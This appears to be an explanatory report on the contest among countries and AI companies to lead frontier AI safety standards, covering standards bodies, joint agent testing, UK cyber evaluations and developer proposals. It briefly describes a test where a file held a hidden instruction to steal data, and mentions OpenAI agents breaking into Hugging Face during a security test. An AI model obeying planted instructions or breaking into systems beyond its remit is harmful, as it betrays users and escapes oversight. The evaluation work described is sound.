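# International competition to lead AI safety standards

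## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

An AI safety standard is an agreed, written method for testing, measuring, reporting or limiting the dangers of an AI system. These dangers range from a chatbot that leaks its user's bank details to a model that can take over a company's computer network without human help. Most of these standards are voluntary, but they matter because governments and buyers can later make them a condition for selling a product in a large market.

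Countries compete to write AI safety standards. The contest centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. The leading American developers argue that the United States should lead the work, and many in Washington warn that otherwise other countries, especially China, will set the rules. China has proposed a new international organisation for AI. European governments and other middle powers, which have enough wealth, skill or market size to influence the rules, want standards that neither the United States nor China controls.

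### Four kinds of standard

In debates over which country leads on AI safety standards, "standard" can mean a measurement method, a threshold, a process rule or an interoperability standard. A country can lead on one and have little influence on another.

A measurement method sets out how to run a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It covers evaluations in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. The Network advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, to check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement, and to grade all models by the same criteria. However, an evaluator who wants to find the most that each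 model can do may need a different prompt for each, because wording that suits one model can hide the ability of another. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow all of it and still not know whether a score is alarming.

A threshold supplies that judgement by specifying which results are too dangerous, such as "No release if the model completes a simulated network attack in more than one attempt out of ten." The marking scheme for a single task can also contain a small threshold. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the Network scored AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent that received a malicious request passed only if it refused outright, and failed if it completed even part of the request. When a file contained a hidden instruction to steal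 data, an agent passed if it ignored the instruction, but failed if it refused the user's harmless task. A more cautious government might well count that refusal as a pass. Such choices depend on how much risk a government will accept, so *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper, places safety thresholds among the standards that like-minded countries can best settle among themselves.

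Process rules concern what a developer documents, checks and reports. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for the management systems with which organisations govern their use of AI. Two related standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing how a system may affect people and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of the auditors who certify companies. An auditor who works to these standards examines how a company operates, but need not find out what its models can do, such as whether they can hack into a bank. Rules on reporting AI incidents to the authorities or the public are also process rules.

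Interoperability standards let systems connect, as internet protocols do. They have large commercial stakes but affect safety mostly indirectly. They may soon matter more, because AI agents from different companies will need common ways to interact. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some experts at a July 2026 meeting thought the United States and China might split over standards for agents. "Interoperability" also has a legal sense. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "regulatory interoperability" to mean deliberate overlap between countries' rules, which spares companies from facing different rules in every market.

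### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Legislators can cite a standard in a statute or write a testing requirement directly into the law. New York City wrote one into Local Law 144 in 2021. As Faveri and colleagues recount, the law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, instead relies on separate technical standards to spell out many of its requirements.

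Governments are also large customers. A ministry that buys software can demand test results from every supplier without any new law, which Faveri and colleagues call the "power of the purse". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, partly with such buyers in mind. It expects the practices to inform purchasing decisions as well as the work of technical staff.

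Trade law can make international standards close to a default for national regulation. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member countries to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that creates its own test for an imported product can therefore face a complaint from a trading partner. However, the agreement covers goods, and it is uncertain whether it applies to AI sold as an online service.

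### The venues

The main formal standards body for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country. According to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating members (up from 39 a year earlier), 26 observers and more than 800 experts by September 2025. It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, including new projects on testing AI systems and reporting AI incidents.

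Each participating country has one vote, whatever its size. Under ISO's procedure, a new project needs a simple majority of the participating members, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. A working group then writes the draft. To become an International Standard, the finished text needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If all 49 members voted, 33 would have to agree, so neither the United States nor China can pass or block a text alone.

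Drafters make most of the choices before the votes, though. ISO's rules require working-group members to act as independent experts and not as national delegates, but the members still have employers. Marta Janczarski, for example, leads SC 42's group on foundational standards as the nominee of Ireland's national body, and Faveri and colleagues list her among their advisers as a National Standards Officer at Microsoft. Such double roles are common in standards work, where companies supply much of the expertise, so a count of national seats is a poor guide to influence. The United States still does well by that count. An American chairs SC 42, in a term that ISO lists as ending in late 2027, and the American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat. British experts jointly lead the group on testing, and a Chinese expert leads the one on computational methods.

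The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency in which governments hold the votes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* reports criticism that the ITU's loose procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including major American companies, have dropped out. The ITU is still active on AI, and held a workshop on testing in July 2026 during a summit at which a Chinese research academy launched an initiative to pool evaluation methods across countries.

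CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write the technical standards that support the EU AI Act. National bodies vote there too, but larger countries' votes carry more weight. The first standard from their joint AI committee was approved in the summer of 2026.

National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. They include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both belong to the International Network, but China does not. ISO admits only one body per country, so an institute has no vote of its own in SC 42. It can advise its national standards body or persuade that body to nominate one of the institute's staff as an expert.

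International AI summits bring together heads of government, ministers and company executives, and produce political declarations, not technical texts. The United Nations has the widest membership, and all 193 member states could take part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. A separate 40-member scientific panel reviews the evidence for member states, and its co-chairs chose to make no policy recommendations.

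### One test, from design to condition of sale

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can help an attacker break into computers. The following example combines stages that different tests have reached, but its last stage is hypothetical.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built such a test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. At this stage the institute's own staff have almost all the influence. They chose to put no human defenders on the network and no penalty on actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that, as a result, success shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but does not show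 whether it can attack well-defended ones.

The institute then ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The evaluators allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Performance was still rising at that limit, so a lower limit would have made the model look weaker, and the institute expects that a higher one would have made it look stronger. The developer also has influence over testing, since an outside evaluator generally needs the company's cooperation to test a model before its public release.

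Next, other institutes copy the method. They did this with simpler cyber tests in an exercise whose results the Network published in July 2025. The UK led the work on cyberattacks, and the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two public sets of hacking tasks on two open models. They started with common settings: ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. They then changed the settings one at a time. Raising the temperature made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, unlike the later result for Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* records that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so some failures may have been due more to the test environment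 than to the models. Whoever writes the common set-up has the most influence at this stage, followed by those with enough staff to run it and argue over the results.

The Network's 2026 guidance, shared by ten members, builds mainly on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Outsiders could influence that draft too. Researchers at Princeton University, for instance, sent NIST their findings on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). However, tests of agents, such as a simulated network attack, fall outside the main scope of the Network's guidance, which refers evaluators to other texts for these, including NIST's.

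A formal standard requires a proposal from a country. In April 2026, Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI that covers benchmark tests and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a release from two Singaporean agencies, presents the project as an extension of the country's own testing frameworks. A small country can gain a good deal of influence this way, because the other members start from its draft. The project is at an early stage, and ISO lists it as a technical specification, which has a shorter approval procedure than a full International Standard. It covers systems that turn text prompts into text, so a test in which an agent attacks a network would probably need a separate project.

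AI safety standards are hard to keep current because models improve quickly. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. UK AISI reported in May 2026 that, within about a month of the first Mythos Preview results, a newer version of the same model had solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, along with a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to solve. A standard that named either network as its test would have been out of date before the committee finished voting. It would last longer if it instead described how to build and run such networks, though this would leave more discretion to whoever builds them.

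In the final, imagined stage, a government bars companies from selling a model to its hospitals and power companies unless an approved evaluator has tested it by the standard method and it has scored below a set limit. An international committee in which dozens of countries voted may have written the method, but the government itself sets the limit, approves the evaluators and chooses which products the rule covers, subject to any pressure from its own legislators, companies and security agencies. Foreign developers can lobby or decline to sell there, but their governments have no vote on these decisions.

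### Where the frontier developers are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the most capable public models as of late 2026, are all based in California. Meta, Microsoft and xAI are also American. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is based in London, but its parent company is subject to American law. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, in Paris. Computing power is even more concentrated than the companies are. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to the UN's scientific panel, as cited by Tanner and colleagues.

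This makes the contest uneven, and voting rules do not correct it. The United States and Singapore each have one vote in SC 42, but the United States is home to most frontier developers, so it also has legal power over the companies and the easiest access to their models. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access to models before release. Washington has shown that it can also restrict access. Its hold on the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 led many partner countries to seek assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

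Other governments mostly depend on a developer's goodwill, on models already on the market, or on open-weight models. But they control entry to their own markets, and the larger the market, the harder it is for a developer to ignore its conditions for entry.

### Timeline

- **1–2 November 2023:** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU are among the signatories of its declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
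- **May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agree to cooperate on the science of AI safety.
- **November 2024:** Nine countries and the EU launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris. The United States and the UK decline to sign its declaration.
- **June 2025:** The US government renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
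- **July 2025:** The International Network publishes its first joint tests of AI agents. Chinese premier Li Qiang proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).
- **December 2025:** The International Network drops "Safety" from its name and becomes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK takes over as coordinator, as announced in DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a British government release.
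- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- **April 2026:** SC 42 meets in Singapore, which puts forward ISO/IEC 42119-8.
- **2 June 2026:** President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up the voluntary scheme for access before release.
- **15–17 June 2026:** G7 leaders meet AI executives at Évian, France.
- **6–7 July 2026:** The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
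- **17–20 July 2026:** China hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries sign the agreement to establish WAICO.
- **24 July 2026:** Australia publishes the International Network's first guidance on testing methods.
- **2 August 2026:** The EU AI Act's transparency rules take effect. The EU has by then put off the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

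## The case for leadership by the country where the leading developers are based

A developer's home country is the country where it is based and whose government has legal power over it. For most frontier developers that is the United States, and the companies argue that this makes it the natural leader on AI safety standards. They stress different parts of the argument, but put together it has five premises:

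1. The home country has legal power over the developers, so it can order them to submit a model for testing or to withdraw it.
2. It can get access to models before their release.
3. It has most of the people who can test such models, and most of the computing power that large tests require.
4. Its security agencies know about threats that private testers do not.
5. Foreign developers want to sell in its market, so it can set conditions for them too.

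On this view, the home country's tests will be the most competent and the easiest to enforce, and other countries will do better to build on them than to start from nothing.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, comes closest to stating the whole argument. It lists what the US government has that no private company can copy: classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, secure computing facilities, and the ability to coordinate with other governments. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* applies the same reasoning within the United States, arguing that the federal government should lead testing because no single state can fully match its expertise, resources and access.

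The argument would hold even if no other country wanted to write the rules, unlike the warning that rivals will write them if the developers' home country does not.

### How well the premises hold

The US government demonstrated its legal power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports of a way around their safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The company then negotiated for their release for two and a half weeks, with no established procedure to follow. To avoid the same outcome, OpenAI agreed to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had vetted, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* recounts. A foreign government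 could have banned these models from its own market, but it could hardly have taken them offline everywhere.

Early access is less secure. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, points out that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Congress could make access a legal duty, and other countries mostly could not. Probably the best single reason to want the home country in charge of testing is that it could require access even to models that never go on sale. A company may use its strongest model only internally, for instance to help develop the next one, and a foreign government cannot reach such a model by controlling its own market. OpenAI's blueprint asks for periodic independent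 assessments partly because tests triggered by a release would miss powerful systems that a company keeps to itself.

The United States has the experts and the computing power, but mostly in its companies. The Council on Foreign Relations paper describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource of all. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI, the government's testing centre, permanent, fund it properly, let it hire quickly at competitive pay and give it access to classified computers. So many requests suggest that the centre is far from matching the industry it tests.

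Security knowledge is harder for other countries to match. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which facts are both secret and useful, and only a few governments do. This supports the claim that American tests would be competent. But secrecy also weakens the claim that everyone else could use those tests, because the results are hard to share and other countries cannot build on a test they are not allowed to see. A Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that a body testing frontier models would soon produce findings that are national security assets, and would itself become a prime target for spies.

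The premise about market access supports leadership by any large economy, not only the home country, because developers also want to enter markets such as the European Union's. Control of a market also gives a government little control over open-weight models once someone has published them. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Axios that within 18 months such models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control.

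### Four proposals

On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

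The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and the scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class". Developers of such models would share them with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it shows signs of deception or tries to get around its safeguards. Companies would advise on the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace tests that had become too easy, perhaps every quarter.

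Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of 2026. He claims only that the United States' economic and technical standing makes it well placed to take the first step, and he hopes other countries will then agree on shared standards.

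In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for compulsory tests from the start. He compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The tester could be a federal agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would limit this power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

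Internationally, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies with compatible safety rules. Members would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject the use of AI for repression. He would admit less like-minded countries once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join. But for now he wants to tighten controls on chip exports to China, because he credits the existing controls with a large part of the American lead.

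OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the February 2026 summit in India that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He developed the idea in the Financial Times at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises his plan for a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman also thought the forum could restrain the commercial pressure on developers to race each other at the expense of safety.

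This scheme rewards compliance with access to American models. The IAEA's strength comes instead from its inspectors, who can visit a nuclear plant and see what is going on there. Outsiders see very little of what happens in the data centres where developers train models, and SiliconANGLE notes that this makes it much harder to tell whether a company is following the rules or racing ahead in secret. A country that complied might therefore get access without knowing whether the American developers had complied too.

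OpenAI followed with a more detailed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September 2026. One section is headed "The United States should lead". Under the plan, CAISI and national industry bodies would develop the standards, building on the AI institutes of ten other countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The plan emphasises recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI that increasingly takes over the work of developing its successors.

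*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes what the standards could cover, including how to measure the amount of autonomous research inside an AI company, which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. OpenAI's own AI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and code, during a security test. OpenAI called the incident a preview of the risks, though not a direct result of self-improvement.

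OpenAI stresses that the standards would not be licences or mandatory reviews before release, and that each government would decide whether to write them into law. The company wants stricter rules in the United States, where its June blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had the staff and equipment. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

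| Proposal | Who decides on a release | What is compulsory | Where China stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: a body like FINRA | The developer at first, later the standards body (for the US market) | Nothing at first, later a pass before US deployment | No stated role, but Chinese frontier models would face the same tests |
| Amodei: rules like the FAA's | The US government, on the evidence of outside testers | Tests, security measures and incident reports | Outside the coalition and cut off from advanced chips |
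| Altman: a forum like the IAEA | Not specified | Following the rules, as the price of access | Has varied |
| OpenAI: standards through CAISI and partners | Each national government, if it chooses | Nothing, unless a government makes it law | Not among the ten partner countries |

OpenAI's position on China has shifted. In May 2026 it supported a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. In June the company spoke of a forum for democracies. The September plan includes no Chinese institution, although OpenAI wrote that the standards should not favour particular countries. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Washington was then exploring an AI hotline with Beijing. The IAEA comparison favours including China, since that agency operated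 while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. Members of a democratic forum could share tests with each other, but the forum would have no direct control over the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models.

### The lunch at Évian

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis presented their ideas to heads of government on 17 June 2026, at a closed lunch on the last day of the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. About a dozen technology executives attended, including the heads of Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. President Trump brought his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury.

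Altman was the first executive to speak, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He asked for an international forum to set common testing standards and told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis, who called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, and Amodei, who urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". One person familiar with the discussion told CNBC that Amodei wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China.

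Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to two people who knew about the talks. An OpenAI official said that Carney compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. China belongs to the G20, so his comparison suggests a broader membership than the executives had in mind.

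Trump called the meeting "excellent". He said that "we have to be very careful with" AI and that the United States was ahead of China, but Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* records no promise from him to set up a forum. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave the most enthusiastic account, telling reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a US-led forum for democracies and that its standards could be a pathway to continued access to frontier models.

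The evidence for this agreement is thin and comes mostly from OpenAI and unnamed sources. The lunch produced no binding commitments. The other leaders also had good reason to want guaranteed access, because Washington had forced Anthropic's best models offline around the world five days before the lunch. A leader could acknowledge that the United States was able to lead without promising to adopt whatever it decided.

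### From a federal regulator to an industry body

In July 2026 it looked as if the US government might adopt Hassabis's plan. Three days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a FINRA-style body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled.

The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of an American news report, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes",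 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a safety standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to set up the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They have provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have launched.

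According to Li, the Authority would support third-party tests before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for the job and wanted to add to its tests, but nobody had decided how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work. The group expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of evaluations, and to include them if their models became capable enough. The companies had not said what would happen to a member that broke the rules.

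The possible leaders on the list were eminent and bipartisan. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advised CAISI and sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which shows how small the pool of experts is. The group had not yet approached some of the people on the list.

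Without government involvement, the plan loses much of the home country's advantage. The Authority could not compel a developer to hand over a model, keep a foreign model out of the American market or order the security agencies to help. It would have experts, computing power and early access to its members' models, but an industry body in any country could have those. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, the Authority would answer to the companies that founded it, unless Congress or the White House stepped in later.

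### Who would write the rules

The move to self-regulation strengthened an objection critics had raised from the start: that the companies would write rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* explains how this could happen even with good intentions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but disputed "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Gomez has his own interests to protect because Cohere competes with these developers, but his objection may still be valid.

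The companies would gain something from common standards. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* presents a clear and predictable review as a way to release models on time, instead of "an unpredictable bottleneck". This wish is understandable after the improvised restrictions of June. A single set of tests would also spare the companies the cost of satisfying each country separately.

Brookings, a Washington think tank that lists Google and Meta among its donors, recommended that the G7 accept the companies' offer with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable. Its commentary cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force blacklists countries that ignore its standards, which has serious consequences for them in the financial markets. Brookings also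 wants the standards to cover how AI companies treat competitors and customers, for example whether smaller developers can get the computing power they need. It warns that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be acting.

Authors at the Council on Foreign Relations compare a testing body that AI companies pay for to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public members a majority on its board, but the authors note a lasting concern that such members can develop conflicts of interest of their own. The authors would therefore separate defining "safe" and "tested" from running the tests. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the definitions, while AI companies could fund shared testing equipment. This is a more precise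 remedy than a public majority on the board, because it keeps the companies' money away from the decisions where their interests matter most. It would still need a willing funder, and the authors expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry.

Hassabis's answer is a board with an independent majority and seats for open-source representatives, along with tests that the companies cannot see in advance. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each should check the other. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) replies that frontier developers already write their own safety rules, so public standards would reduce their power. He would apply the requirements only to the few well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems. He adds that industry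 standards would "complement—not replace" the mandatory federal rules that OpenAI wants Congress to pass.

These replies work better for the original proposals than for the planned Authority. An exemption for small companies protects them from the cost of testing but gives them no say over the threshold where it ends, which was Gomez's complaint. Lehane's main answer depends on Congress passing a federal law for the industry standards to complement, and no such law existed when he wrote. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an older safety group founded by the same three companies and Microsoft, told The Information that firms and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

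### Testing and thresholds

Most of the premises support American leadership of testing. Legal power and early access let an evaluator examine a model before it can do harm, and expertise and secret knowledge make the examination better. But these advantages don't establish how much risk is acceptable. Two countries could trust the same test, agree that a model gives a novice a 5 per cent better chance of making a dangerous virus, and still disagree about whether to allow the model.

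The case for American leadership on thresholds would need further premises, including that the United States has thresholds to offer. In mid-2026 it had none. When the US government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission, according to the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* (June 2026). Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) likewise found that the government was willing to stop a model but had no clear answer on who should decide or what evidence should count.

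The companies' plans do not fill this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the OpenAI blueprint with the same title, points out that the blueprint's main requirements rely on evaluation methods, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors that do not yet exist. It adds that the thresholds are also undefined, and that policymakers would have to develop much of what is missing. According to Amodei, Anthropic has found with its own voluntary rules that a fixed list of requirements can take up almost all of a company's effort with things that turn out to matter little, while omitting some of the largest risks. A government that exported its first thresholds could spread the same mistake to every country that adopted them.

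The case for American leadership also depends on other countries accepting about as much risk as the United States does, or at least accepting its right to choose for them. They would also have to believe that American officials would judge American models as strictly as foreign ones. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, and her co-authors do not want to leave these choices to a few companies or powerful states. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall accepts that Altman's forum would be better than having every country improvise alone, but calls for a global agency.

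OpenAI's September plan mostly avoids the problem by leaving legal limits to national governments. But a standard specifying which automated research needs immediate human review would itself set a threshold, and Lehane wants governments to share "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. Hassabis's plan would go further in practice. Once frontier models had to pass the American tests to enter the American market, French or Chinese developers who wanted customers there would have to reach the same pass mark.

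## Why the United States government wants leadership without global rules

The Trump administration agrees with the developers that the United States should lead on AI, but it rejects global rules as the way to do it. It believes that a country gains influence over AI by having the best models and selling them widely, and that global rules would slow American companies down and give rival governments a say over their products. In its view, American agencies can test for the most serious security threats at home, and the government can settle other issues through deals with individual countries or small groups of allies.

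### Influence through exports

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is the fullest official statement of this position. Its international chapter calls for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards worldwide, and for turning the current American lead into "an enduring global alliance". Under the full text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards. Any country willing to join the alliance could buy one, on security terms that the US government approves.

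Exports can set standards without a vote. A health ministry that buys an exported AI package also gets the seller's security settings, test reports and ways of recording errors. Its staff learn to use them, local companies build products that fit them, and the ministry's next contract will probably require compatibility with them. A formal committee might take years to achieve as much. In telecommunications, for example, Huawei equipment came to be used in over 70 per cent of 4G networks in sub-Saharan Africa with help from a Chinese government programme, according to *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025). The Action Plan warns that if the United States does not meet demand for AI, other countries will turn to its rivals.

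The strongest part of the administration's case is probably that a global rule on frontier models would fall mainly on American companies, while dozens of countries would share the votes. If the rule delayed each release by three months, most of those countries would lose little, and a Chinese competitor would gain three months. Washington can therefore reasonably expect other governments to favour stricter rules than it would choose, even if they all act in good faith.

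The administration acknowledges that AI poses risks. The Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and calls for research on how to control them. It also says that the most powerful models may bring new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The plan argues that because the United States leads, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what its adversaries will soon have. By testing its own companies' models, Washington can get early warning of the risks in foreign ones without anyone else's cooperation. However, this gives it no control over those foreign models, and the method works only while the American lead lasts.

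Some of the deals with allies would be made under pressure. The plan calls for allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell adversaries anything that American companies are barred from selling them. If allies do so anyway, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and use of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It also recommends agreements among small groups of countries rather than relying on treaty bodies alone.

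### What Washington objects to in international bodies

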